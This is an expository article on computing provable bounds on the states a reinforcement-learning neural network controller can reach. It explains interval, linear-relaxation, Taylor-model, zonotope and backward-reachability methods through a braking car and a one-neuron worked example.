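# Bounding the states a reinforcement learning controller can reach

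## What it means to bound the states a learned controller can reach

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. The controller acts on a system, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward for the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the controller so that later attempts score higher. Engineers use this method when good behaviour is easier to score than to program, as in braking a car or docking a spacecraft. A high score describes only the runs that took place, and a controller in use will meet states that none of those runs visited. Reachability analysis instead computes a set that provably contains every state the controlled system can reach, then checks whether that set includes any dangerous states.

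### A braking car as a closed loop

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, analysed an emergency brake simple enough to follow by hand. A car detects a stationary vehicle ahead, and from that moment a neural network works the brake. Two numbers describe the situation, the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v, and together they make up the *state*. The *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. In this car it is a network with two inputs, hidden layers of 50 and 30 neurons, and one output, the braking force. The system under control is the *plant*, which Tran and colleagues reduced to two equations with a time step of one fifteenth of a second:

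d(t+1) = d(t) − v(t)/15

v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)/15

Here u is the acceleration, negative while the car brakes; a second small network converts braking force into u. Policy and plant together form the *closed loop*. With x for the state and f for the plant equations, it reads

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))).

Each action shapes the next observation, and in this simple form the starting state fixes the entire run.

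The network trained for 1,000 episodes in CARLA, a driving simulator, starting about 100 metres from an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h. In one run the car began 97.3 metres away at 25.55 metres per second and stopped 8.53 seconds later, 1.88 metres short of the obstacle. That run covers one starting state, whereas a proof covers every state in a declared *initial set*, here every combination of a distance between 97 and 97.5 metres with a speed between 25.2 and 25.5 metres per second. A proof also needs an *unsafe set*, the states the system must never enter. Tran and colleagues counted a state as unsafe once the time left before impact was no longer than the time a full brake takes, about two seconds at 25 metres per second. The *horizon*, the stretch of time the proof covers, was 60 steps, or four seconds.

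The *reachable set* contains every state the closed loop can reach from the initial set. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) defines it step by step. R(0) is the initial set, and R(t+1) contains every state the closed loop can move to from a state in R(t). The system is safe up to a horizon T if none of R(0), R(1), …, R(T) contains an unsafe state. A physical system can also enter the unsafe set between steps. At 25.5 metres per second the car covers 1.7 metres between updates, so it could pass through a thin unsafe region without being inside it at any step. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) therefore also bounds the "tube" of states that the plant passes through between actions.

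Tran and colleagues proved their car safe for the four seconds. The car in the run described above took more than twice that long to stop, so a similar car would still be moving when the four seconds end. The proof shows that full braking would still work at that point, but not whether the network will go on to brake hard enough.

### Why test runs cannot settle the question

The car's initial set spans only half a metre in position and 0.3 metres per second in velocity, but it contains infinitely many states, and simulation checks them one at a time. In *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Chen and Sankaranarayanan show how simulation can miss behaviour, using a small system that switches between four modes, each with its own equations. They ran it 5,000 times from random starting states, and only six runs reached one particular mode. At that rate, a tester who ran it 500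 times would have about a 55% chance of never seeing that mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations found no violation, although a more exhaustive method found one quite easily.

A fine enough grid of test runs can bound the reachable states, given a limit on how fast two neighbouring runs can drift apart. But that limit has to hold for every state in the region, so it is the same sort of claim as a reachable-state bound and needs proof just as much. Some tools, such as C2E2, which Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe, combine simulated runs with limits of this kind. Random tests alone can support estimates of the probability of failure, but not a guarantee over the whole set.

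### One decision or many

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts methods partly by whether they check the network by itself, leaving out the physics. A check of this kind, which the survey calls "step-wise", determines whether any input in a given set makes the network produce a forbidden output. In the survey's example, a robot steers by lidar, a laser rangefinder, and takes whichever action scores highest among forward, left and right. When an obstacle is straight ahead, "forward" must never score highest, for any sensor noise within a stated limit. An analyst can check this from the network's weights alone.

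The multi-step question about the same robot is whether any run from the initial set ever reaches a collision. The analyst needs the plant equations, or at least a conservative approximation of them, to answer it. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists correct and useful models of the environment among the open challenges in verifying such controllers.

A policy can pass the one-step checks and still crash. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car that has not yet collided but is already going too fast to stop in time, because of an action that may have been taken many steps earlier. Small errors can also add up, as Marzari and colleagues stress. Suppose the braking network always decelerates by half a metre per second squared too little. After one step, the car is only 0.03 metres per second too fast, an error that few limits on individual actions would catch. After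 60 steps, by the two equations above, it is 2 metres per second too fast and about 4 metres closer to the obstacle than intended, which exceeds the margin of less than 2 metres left at the end of the simulator run.

A controller's errors change its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's, and sometimes this lets the controller partly correct them. For example, if an error leaves a vehicle going too fast, a policy that brakes harder at higher speed will cancel part of the excess. A single odd action may therefore be harmless, and a one-step check can be too strict as well as too lenient.

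The tools for the two questions were developed separately. Computer scientists and control theorists have studied reachability for physical systems under digital control since the early 1990s, while the first verifiers for neural networks analyzed the network in isolation. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019) were among the researchers who combined the two in the late 2010s. Their paper, *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, builds an analysis of the network into Flow*, an existing reachability tool for differential equations.

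Multi-step work still seems to be the smaller field. Marzari and colleagues mark only three entries as multi-step in their table of methods. That count is a little strict, since they list as "step-wise" a later version of NNV, the toolbox Tran and colleagues used to analyse their closed loop.

### The proof rule and its three verdicts

For most systems of this kind, nobody can compute the reachable set exactly, so tools compute an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and possibly some states that cannot occur. This excess is called *conservatism*. One step of the braking car shows where the extra states come from. From anywhere in the initial set, the car ends up between 95.3 and 95.82 metres from the obstacle one step later. Only a car that began at 97 metres and 25.5 metres per second, the top speed in the set, gets as close as 95.3 metres. But a tool that stores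 distance and speed as separate ranges also pairs 95.3 metres with the lowest speed, which no real run produces if the braking is the same across the set.

An over-approximation of the reachable states can still prove safety. If it avoids the unsafe set, so do the states the system can actually reach, and the system is safe up to the horizon. Kresse and colleagues call such a controller "certified safe". For the proof to hold, the over-approximation must cover every run the true system could take. A method that meets this condition is *sound*, meaning that, given its model, it never declares an unsafe system safe.

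If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe set, that alone doesn't prove the controller unsafe, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that cannot occur. The exception is when the whole over-approximation at some step lies inside the unsafe set. Every run is then unsafe at that step, because the over-approximation contains every state the controller can actually reach. Otherwise, proving a controller unsafe takes a concrete failing run. Researchers call the search for one falsification, and Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that it is good at finding bugs but offers no guarantee when it finds none.

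This leaves a tool with three possible verdicts. *Verified* means that the bound avoids the unsafe set, *falsified* means that the tool has a failing run, and *unknown* means that it has neither. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) uses these verdicts to present a yearly competition for tools that analyse closed loops. (Networks in isolation have a separate competition, VNN-COMP.) A failing run needs some care because ordinary simulation is not sound. CORA, one of the four competing tools, usually starts by simulating random runs. If one breaks the specification, CORA recomputes that run with sets before it reports a falsification.

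An "unknown" result may reflect the tool's limits more than the controller's behavior. CORA returned "unknown" for one network that controls a two-link pendulum, but CROWN-Reach verified the same network after cutting the initial set into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it in about 14 minutes. Chen and Sankaranarayanan had similarly mixed results for two versions of an automated insulin pump. They proved that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours with one version but could not establish that limit for the other, which is not evidence that the patient would exceed it.

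The procedure of Tran and colleagues returns either "safe" or "uncertain". They raised the car's starting speed in steps until the verdict became uncertain. The car was proved safe at speeds up to 26 metres per second when it started 90 to 100 metres away, but only up to 4 when it started 10 to 20 metres away. By their own formula, a full brake at 10 metres stops a car travelling at more than 15 metres per second. Their early definition of danger may explain part of this gap. The network may also brake badly at close range, since it trained on starts near 100 metres, or the bound may be too loose there. An "uncertain" verdict doesn't show which explanation is right, so the speeds they list mark a region proved safe, which may be smaller than the whole safe region.

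### What "all inputs" covers

A controller verified as safe for "all inputs" is safe, within the model, for every state in the declared initial set and every disturbance in the declared range. Everett includes the disturbances in the equations, adding one bounded error to the plant's motion and another to the policy's observation at each step. The proof assumes only that these errors stay within their ranges, regardless of how likely each value is, so it covers even a run in which every error takes its worst value. It does not cover unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise. Everett suggests cutting such noise off at a confidence interval, which leaves the rare large errors outside the proof.

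A proof covers only the starting states and conditions it declares. The simulator run that began at 25.55 metres per second falls outside the initial set of the 60-step proof by 0.05. In the competition's car-following benchmark, the gap between two cars starts anywhere from 79 to 100 metres, and the lead car slows for five seconds under a fixed acceleration command of −2. All four tools verified that the follower keeps a safe distance under these conditions, but their proofs don't cover a lead car that brakes harder.

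In another benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues, the result depends on which disturbances are allowed. Neural networks advise a pilot on how to avoid a second aircraft, and the specification covers every acceleration the pilot may choose in response. Because some tools cannot handle all these choices efficiently, the rules allow them to fix in advance how the pilot chooses. For an aircraft descending at 22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the system when the pilot always chose the middle acceleration, but falsified it when the pilot always chose the one that brought the aircraft closer together.

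The declaration should also include the model. Three of the four tools verified a network that controls a single pendulum, and the fourth, immrax, falsified it. These results do not conflict, because immrax analysed a different closed loop. The benchmark holds each action constant for 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax treats the network as acting continuously. Only measurements on a real pendulum could show whether either loop matches it.

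## How a reachable-state bound is computed

A tool computes the bound one control step at a time, using an initial set, a disturbance range and a model. At each step, it encloses the current states in a simple shape, such as a box, and bounds the actions the network can produce anywhere in that shape. It then applies the plant equations to the states and actions together. The result encloses every possible next state and is the starting set for the next step.

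The true set of next states rarely has a simple shape, so each cycle adds some slack. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, write one cycle as

X(t+1) = q(X(t)) ⊕ E(t)

where X(t) is the enclosure at step t, q is a simple function that approximates one step of the closed loop, and E(t) is a set that contains the approximation error at every point of X(t). The sign ⊕ stands for adding every element of one set to every element of the other. Soundness follows by induction. X(0) contains the initial set. If X(t) contains every state reachable at step t, then X(t+1) contains every state reachable one step later, since approximation plus error covers the true step from each point of X(t). The argument never requires q to be accurate. A poor approximation only makes E(t) larger and the bound looser.

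A system with one state and two neurons is enough to show where the looseness comes from:

x' = x + u

u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x)

Here x' is the next state. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z), is the most common building block in these networks and equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. When x is positive only the first neuron is on, and when x is negative only the second is. Either way u = −0.5x, so every step halves the state. From the initial set [−1, 1] the reachable sets are [−0.5, 0.5], then [−0.25, 0.25], and so on. Simplifying the controller by eye like this is impractical with three hundred neurons, so the methods below work directly from the weights.

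### Ranges alone lose the feedback

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, stores every quantity as a range and works only with the endpoints. For x in [−1, 1], each ReLU's output is in [0, 1], so the action u is in [−0.5, 0.5]. Adding the ranges of x and u gives [−1.5, 1.5] for the next state, which is three times as wide as the true range.

The range for u is exact here, because the policy produces every action from −0.5 to 0.5. All the excess comes from the final addition. The state could reach 1.5 only if the policy pushed it up by 0.5 at x = 1, but at x = 1 the policy pushes it down by 0.5. When the tool reduces the policy to a range, it discards the information about which action belongs to which state, and a feedback controller depends on that pairing. Without control, this plant keeps x where it is, so x moves towards zero only because the policy matches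 the action to the state.

The loss also compounds with each step, because interval arithmetic turns any enclosure [−r, r] into [−1.5r, 1.5r]. After ten steps the bound is about ±57.7, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

Researchers ran into this problem as soon as they combined network verifiers with tools for analysing the plant. Sherlock, an early verifier, computes the range of a network's output by combining integer programming with local search. Dutta and colleagues paired it with Flow*, which handles differential equations, to analyse a cart on a spring that a rotating weight has to bring to rest. The initial set was only 0.01 wide in each of the four state variables, but the overestimate grew so fast that the analysis could not continue past two control steps. In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) trace the same kind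 of overestimate in other early methods to the assumption that the network could output either of its extreme actions at every state.

Interval methods remain in use because they require little computation. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) describes how to connect an interval bound for the plant with a separate one for the network to bound the closed loop. Most current tools, though, keep track of at least some of the dependence between state and action.

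### Lines instead of ranges

Linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one above it and one below. If a neuron's input cannot change sign, the ReLU is a straight line over the input range and the relaxation is exact. If the input range crosses zero, the upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends. For an input z in [−1, 1], that line is (z+1)/2. The lower line is az, which stays at or below the ReLU for any slope a from 0 to 1.

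To bound the next state from above, start from

x' = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

The first ReLU has a minus sign, so its lower line, ax, gives the upper bound on x'. The second has a plus sign, so its upper line, (1−x)/2, does. Substituting both gives

x' ≤ x − 0.5ax + 0.25(1−x) = (0.75 − 0.5a)x + 0.25.

Over the range of x, the right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 1 − 0.5a. By symmetry, the lower bound is −(1 − 0.5a). Unlike interval arithmetic, this calculation collected all the terms in x before using the range, so the policy's pull towards zero could cancel part of the state.

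How much of it cancels depends on the slope:

| Treatment of each ReLU | Bound after 1 step | Bound after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Range only | ±1.5 | ±57.7 |
| Lines, lower slope 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| Lines, lower slope 0.5 | ±0.75 | ±0.056 |
| Lines, lower slope 1 | ±0.5 | ±0.00098 |
| True reachable set | ±0.5 | ±0.00098 |

Suppose the specification requires the state to lie within 0.9 of zero after one step. For the same controller, the result is "unknown" with slope 0 and "verified" with slope 0.5. Slope 1 gives the tightest bound here because the largest next state comes from x = 1, where the line az touches the ReLU only if a is 1. Slope 0 would be tighter in a network whose worst case occurs where the neuron is off.

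CROWN, the best-known method of this kind, carries out the same substitution on deep networks. It works backwards from the output layer by layer, and at each neuron the sign of the coefficient determines which line to use. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* that one pass takes about as long as backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. CROWN also has to find the input range of each neuron before it can draw the lines, which adds some work. The simplest method, which also gives the tightest ranges, is to run the same procedure with each of these neurons as the output.

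An extension, α-CROWN, uses gradient methods to search for good slopes. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the proof still holds. The verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, combines this search with the splitting methods described below. It also computes linear bounds for sines, products and other operations in plant equations, so an engineer can enter the policy and the plant as one calculation, as in the worked example, and bound the next state directly.

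CROWN was designed for networks in isolation. In 2021, Everett and colleagues were among those who extended its linear bounds to closed-loop systems. The tightest tractable method at the time solved a semidefinite program, a kind of optimization problem that is slow to solve, at each step. They replaced it with a linear program, and then with a closed formula that gives the same answer as the linear program about ten times faster. A single bound from their method was looser than the semidefinite one, but it was so fast to compute that they could cut the initial set into pieces and bound each piece separately. In their comparison, this reduced conservatism fivefold in 1/150 of the computing time.

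### Splitting

If we split the running example's initial set at zero, linear relaxation is exact on each half for every choice of slope. On [0, 1], the first neuron is always on and the second is always off, so both are linear there and the next states fill [0, 0.5]. On [−1, 0], the next states fill [−0.5, 0].

Interval arithmetic gains less from the same cut. On [0, 1] it bounds the action by [−0.5, 0] and the next state by [−0.5, 1], because it still ignores how the action depends on the state. With n equal pieces on each side of zero, the bound is ±(0.5 + 0.5/n), so getting within 10% of the true bound of ±0.5 takes ten pieces per side, or 20 in total. An equally fine grid has 160,000 pieces for four state variables and about four thousand trillion for twelve. Splitting can make up for a crude bound when there are few state variables, but the number of pieces needed grows exponentially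 with the number of variables.

In *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops*, Rober and How (2024) report the time and memory needed to verify a simulated ground robot. The robot has three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and has to steer around two obstacles. Proving it safe by uniform splitting took a grid of 6 × 6 × 18 pieces, which they found by trial and error. Over 52 steps, this required 33,696 separate bounds. The computation took nine minutes and used all 32 gigabytes of the machine's memory.

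Modern verifiers avoid uniform grids where they can. According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample, then tries a single bound over the whole set. If neither is conclusive, it splits the set, then keeps splitting only the pieces whose bounds remain inconclusive. It can cut a piece along its longest side, but it usually does better to cut along the variable for which the slope of the linear bound times the width of the piece is largest, since that variable contributes most to the spread of the bound. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of pieces at once.

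A verifier can split on neurons instead of states. It takes an undecided ReLU, one whose input may have either sign, and treats "on" and "off" as separate cases. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to this technique and to extra variables that let the linear bounds use each case's assumption. The number of cases depends on how many neurons are undecided, so this kind of split suits systems with many state variables and few undecided neurons. In the worst case, k undecided neurons produce 2^k cases.

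### Taylor models for plants in continuous time

Most physical plants obey differential equations, so a bound must also cover the time between actions. The running example's plant equation can be read as the result of holding the action u for one second while the state changes at rate u. At time s within that second, the state is x + su, which equals x − 0.5sx under this policy.

That last expression is a polynomial in the starting state and the time. A *Taylor model* stores the reachable states in this form, as a polynomial p and an error interval I, with the true value always in p + I. Because every coordinate of the state is a polynomial in the same starting variables, the model keeps the relationships between coordinates, including curved ones that straight lines would miss. Flow* adds, multiplies and integrates Taylor models, and enlarges the error interval whenever it drops a term.

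A ReLU network is not a polynomial, so Dutta and colleagues sampled its inputs and outputs near the current set and fitted a polynomial by regression. A fit to samples does not guarantee accuracy across the whole set, so they then bounded the largest gap between the network and the polynomial over that set. To do this, they constructed a piecewise-linear function and bounded its distance from the polynomial and from the network separately. Suppose the regression in the running example gave a slightly wrong fit, u ≈ −0.48x. The gap is then at most 0.02, the next state is 0.52x plus an error in [−0.02, 0.02], and the bound is ±0.54. On the cart for which the combination of Sherlock and Flow* failed after two steps, this method still gave a tight bound after twenty.

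Verisig, another tool of that period, handled networks built from sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped units. A sigmoid is the solution of a simple differential equation, so Verisig could rewrite the network as a hybrid automaton, a system that switches between sets of differential equations. An existing tool for analysing the plant could then analyse the network too. For ReLU networks, Dutta and colleagues judged that such a translation often takes too much computation to be practical if done in advance, and that doing it during the analysis causes a great many switches at each step.

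Taylor models require a lot of computation mainly because they can have many terms. A polynomial of degree four has up to 70 terms in four variables and 1,820 in twelve, and each multiplication produces new terms of higher degree. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports that, for networks, linear Taylor models are often too loose after several layers and higher-order ones take too long to compute, so it uses CROWN for the network and Taylor models for the plant.

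Passing CROWN's bounds to a Taylor model makes them looser. A Taylor model holds only one polynomial, but CROWN returns an upper and a lower line that may differ in slope, so the method requires both lines to have the same slope. In the running example, the closest parallel lines that bound each ReLU are z/2 and (z+1)/2, which give a bound of ±0.75 after one step instead of the exact ±0.5.

A Taylor expansion is also very accurate near the point it is built around, but it converges only within a certain distance of that point, and adding terms does not extend that distance. Xie and Alanwar demonstrate this with the function 1/(1+25x²) on [−1, 1]. At degree ten, the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times wider than the function's true range, and a higher degree makes it worse. For an ordinary sigmoid expanded around its midpoint, the distance is π on either side, and for one ten times as steep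 it is π/10. The steepest units are often the ones that switch a controller between modes, so the bound fails first around the states where the controller switches.

Splitting the set into narrower pieces gets around this limit, but each piece then needs its own computation. Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error across the whole set. At degree ten, their enclosure of the same function is only 1.3 times as wide as the true range. They prove that their method can cover a set of any width, although the degree has to grow in proportion to the width.

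### Polynomial zonotopes

A box gives each state variable a separate range, so it loses any link between them, as happened with the braking car's distance and speed. A *zonotope* can keep such links. It describes a set as a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a factor that can take any value from −1 to 1. For example, if two variables are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, a single factor α describes the set as all pairs (α, α). A *polynomial zonotope* also allows products and powers of the factors, so it can describe curves such as the set of all pairs (α, α²).

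In the running example, write the state as x = α. The closest quadratic to each ReLU on [−1, 1] leaves an error range 0.125 wide:

ReLU(α) lies in α/2 + α²/2 + [0, 0.125]

ReLU(−α) lies in −α/2 + α²/2 + [0, 0.125]

The policy gives the two neurons opposite weights, so the squared terms cancel. The next state is 0.5α with an error of at most ±0.0625, so it is bounded by ±0.5625. The previous method, which used parallel lines, gave a bound of ±0.75. The squared terms cancel only because both expressions contain the same α. If the tool had stored the two neurons' outputs as unrelated sets, it would have had to add the ranges of the squared terms.

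The errors of the two neurons do not cancel, because each becomes a new, independent factor. The list of factors grows with every neuron and every step, and multiplication adds further terms. To keep the computation manageable, tools periodically merge the smaller terms into a simpler enclosure, which discards some of the links they had preserved. Keeping more terms makes the bound less conservative but increases computing time.

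### Combining methods in current tools

The four tools in the 2026 competition combine these methods differently. According to Sasaki and colleagues, CORA sends polynomial zonotopes through the network layer by layer and also uses them for the plant. CROWN-Reach bounds the network with CROWN and the plant with Taylor models from Flow*, joins the two symbolically, and splits the initial set as needed. JuliaReach also uses Taylor models for the plant but uses zonotopes for the network. immrax has one algorithm that combines intervals with CROWN and another that uses more general flat-sided sets.

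*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) divides tools into those that use one representation for the whole loop and those that analyse the network and plant separately. A single representation preserves more of the links between network and plant, but one designed for plants may handle large networks badly. Akinwande and colleagues blame this for CORA's difficulties on some of the larger systems they tried. Separate analyses can each use the best available method, but they lose some information when they exchange results.

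Some tools extend a representation used for network verification to the plant, describing both as a single mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, so the program represents the network exactly and only the plant equations need approximating, with piecewise-linear enclosures. The solver must search through combinations of these variables, which limits the method to small ReLU networks. Akinwande and colleagues keep the piecewise-linear enclosures but replace the integer program with CROWN-style bounds and splitting. Their method and the one in the α,β-CROWN tutorial are both recent attempts to apply fast network verifiers to the entire loop.

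### One step at a time or several at once

The tutorial by Li and colleagues computes reachable sets by bounding one step of a discrete-time loop and using the result as the initial set for the next step. Researchers call this *concrete* reachability. The alternative, *symbolic* reachability, combines several steps into one calculation and bounds the last state directly in terms of the first. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) defines both for any number of steps and identifies scalability as the main obstacle to symbolic reachability.

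The difference is hard to see with a single state variable, since an interval already has the right shape. Suppose the running example has a second state variable that obeys the same rule, and the plant also turns the plane by 45 degrees at every step. The initial set is now a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. After one step, the true set is a square with sides half as long, standing on its corner. The smallest upright box around it extends to ±0.71 in both directions. If the tool continues from that box, its bound after the second step is ±0.5.

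But the true set has by then turned 90 degrees and is upright again, at ±0.25. A tool that bounds both steps together can find this set exactly because it never has to fit a box around the tilted square. The excess from repeatedly enclosing an enclosure is called the *wrapping effect*. Akinwande and colleagues suspect this is why CORA, whose zonotopes can tilt, gave tighter results than their own boxes on vehicles that turn.

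Bounding 50 steps at once symbolically means analysing 50 copies of the network and the plant. The tool also needs a range for every intermediate neuron before it can draw any lines. Akinwande and colleagues get these ranges from a quick concrete pass. A purely symbolic analysis of Rober and How's ground robot ran out of memory.

A compromise is to alternate between concrete and symbolic steps, using a few symbolic steps at a time. Rober and How tried an existing method that does this on a fixed schedule, and it finished in under ten seconds but could not prove the robot safe. A loose bound matters only if it touches an obstacle, so their own method takes concrete steps until an enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, then goes back and recomputes that enclosure symbolically from an earlier one. This method proved the robot safe in 9.3 seconds, about as long as the fixed schedule took.

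Symbolic bounds also let Akinwande and colleagues split the set of states at any later step, whereas most tools split only the initial set. This helps when the plant bends or stretches the set midway through a run. On the two systems they compared, splitting at later steps made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting only the initial set, with 96 pieces in both cases.

### Why exactness is out of reach in general

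A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each one, so a tool could in principle compute its behaviour exactly, region by region. The running example has only two regions, but larger networks can have too many for this to be practical.

Even the step-wise check, which leaves out the plant, can be hard to compute. If we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the check is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. But a network with k ReLUs has up to 2^k such patterns. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses these patterns to complete a proof that the problem is NP-complete. Given the right pattern, a computer can confirm a "yes" quickly, but no algorithm can find the answer quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

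A controller often has only a few inputs, which makes the problem easier, but only up to a point. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and n neurons in each hidden layer, the number of linear regions can be of order n^((ℓ−1)d). With 50 neurons in each of two hidden layers, that is about six million regions for two inputs and 6 × 10^40 for twelve. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best possible general method. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time.

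They also show that approximating a network's largest output to within any constant factor is NP-hard. So although fast over-approximation methods such as CROWN always return a valid bound, none can guarantee a bound close to the true value for every network.

The problem is harder in a closed loop, which applies the network repeatedly. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a ReLU network that takes four numbers, returns four numbers, and receives its own output as its next input. No layer is more than four neurons wide, and both the initial set and the target set are boxes. When running time is measured against the number of steps, deciding whether the system reaches the target within that many steps is NP-complete. When running time is measured against the number of digits needed to write down the number of steps, the problem is complete for NEXP, a class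 that provably includes problems no algorithm can solve in polynomial time. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every such network.

The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program, with the program's memory encoded in the digits of the state. The state reaches the target if and only if the program stops. Bournez and colleagues conclude that keeping a network narrow does not make verification tractable, but that restricting the dynamics or the weights might.

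These results concern the hardest cases. A network that encodes a computer program in the digits of its state needs unlimited precision, and there is no reason to expect a controller trained to brake a car to resemble such a network. If a controller steadily pulls the state inwards, as in the running example, a short argument can bound the state for all time. With slope 0.5, linear relaxation proves that every step shrinks the interval [−r, r] by at least a quarter, whatever r is.

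## Bounds for every possible policy and bounds for the trained one

The methods above bound the behaviour of one trained network. Engineers can compute a simpler bound from the limits on its actions alone, without analysing the network. They usually know these limits before training starts, because brakes have a maximum force and motors have a maximum torque.

Suppose the actuator in the running example, x' = x + u, can only apply actions in [−0.5, 0.5]. The network outputs −0.5x, which the actuator clips when x is outside [−1, 1]. An arbitrary policy can move the state by up to 0.5 per step in either direction, so a state that starts in [−1, 1] can be anywhere in [−3, 3] after four steps. The trained policy halves the state at each step, so after four steps the state is in [−0.0625, 0.0625], a range 48 times narrower.

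Interval arithmetic also gives [−3, 3] for this loop. It does not track which action the policy takes in which state, so its result covers every policy whose actions stay within the limits.

### Two sets behind the unsafe set

An analysis can also run backwards, from a target set to the states that lead into it. The target is usually the unsafe set. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, define two such sets for a single step, and Everett, Bunel and Omidshafiei (2022), in *DRIP*, extend the definitions to t steps. If F(x, π) is the state that x reaches after t steps under policy π, the sets are

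R = {x : F(x, π′) is in the target for some permitted policy π′}

P = {x : F(x, π) is in the target for the trained policy π}

R is the *backreachable set* and P is the *backprojection set*. P is contained in R as long as the trained policy respects the limits, because it is then one of the permitted policies. Without the cut-off, the network in the running example would push x = 4 down by 2, and an R computed from the limits would not account for that move.

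Let the unsafe set be x ≥ 2. Some policy can enter it in one step from any x ≥ 1.5, in two steps from any x ≥ 1, and within four steps from any x ≥ 0. The trained policy lowers every state above 1 by 0.5, so the state is unsafe after one step only if it started at 2.5 or higher, and after four steps only if it started at 4 or higher. Those starting states are already unsafe, so the trained policy never enters the unsafe set from below 2.

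A bound over all policies holds even for the worst possible policy, which steers toward the unsafe set at every step. An engineer can compute it before training and keep it when the network changes. If the initial set lies outside R, the system is safe up to the horizon under any policy, without any analysis of the network. But R also contains many states from which the trained policy stays safe. Half of the initial set [−1, 1] lies in R, including x = 0, where the trained policy does not move.

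### Using the larger set to find the smaller one

P is harder to compute than R because the calculation has to get from a network's outputs back to its inputs. A ReLU that outputs 0 could have had any input from 0 downwards, and the weight matrices of a network generally have no inverse. Rober and colleagues avoid running the network in reverse:

1. They compute a box around R from the plant equations and the action limits.
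2. They use CROWN to bound the network's actions over that box.
3. They find the states in the box from which some action within those bounds leads to the target.

The result is an over-approximation of P. R is computed first because it needs only the limits on actions and gives a region over which an ordinary forward method can bound the network's output.

In the running example, suppose the state never leaves [−4, 4]. The one-step R for the unsafe set is then [1.5, 4]. The policy's action is −0.5 everywhere in [1.5, 4], so the third step returns [2.5, 4], which is the true P. If the tool had used the range of actions over all of [−4, 4], it would have allowed any action from −0.5 to 0.5 and returned R again.

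R can still be too large to give a good bound. For example, if the target is the narrow band from 0.2 to 0.3, R is [−0.3, 0.8], because some permitted action leads to the target in one step from anywhere in that interval. The trained policy gets there only from [0.4, 0.6]. Since R includes zero, either neuron could be active or inactive, and CROWN's usual choice of lines gives an estimate of about [0.25, 0.64] instead of [0.4, 0.6]. Everett and colleagues repeat the calculation with the latest estimate in place of R. All of [0.25, 0.64] is positive, so on the second pass the network is linear and the estimate is exactly [0.4, 0.6]. This loop, combined with a switch from boxes to general flat-sided sets, gave bounds up to 371 times tighter than earlier methods, in about 0.3 seconds.

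### When working backwards succeeds and working forwards fails

Rober and colleagues tested their method on a simulated ground robot with an obstacle straight ahead. The robot's network steers it above the obstacle from some starting positions and below it from others. Their forward method encloses the positions at each step in a single box, and a box that contains both routes also contains the obstacle between them, so the method could not prove the robot safe. Splitting the initial set in two would help only if the split followed the exact line where the network switches from one route to the other, which may be difficult to find.

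The backward analysis started from the obstacle. The policy steers away from the obstacle, so few states lead into it, and the estimates of P stayed close to it and never touched the initial set. This proved the robot safe for nine steps. The analysis took 2.35 seconds, compared with 0.5 for the failed forward attempt. They then retrained the network with a deliberate fault that sent the robot towards the obstacle from some positions. The estimates of P grew until they overlapped the initial set, so the method correctly did not certify the policy.

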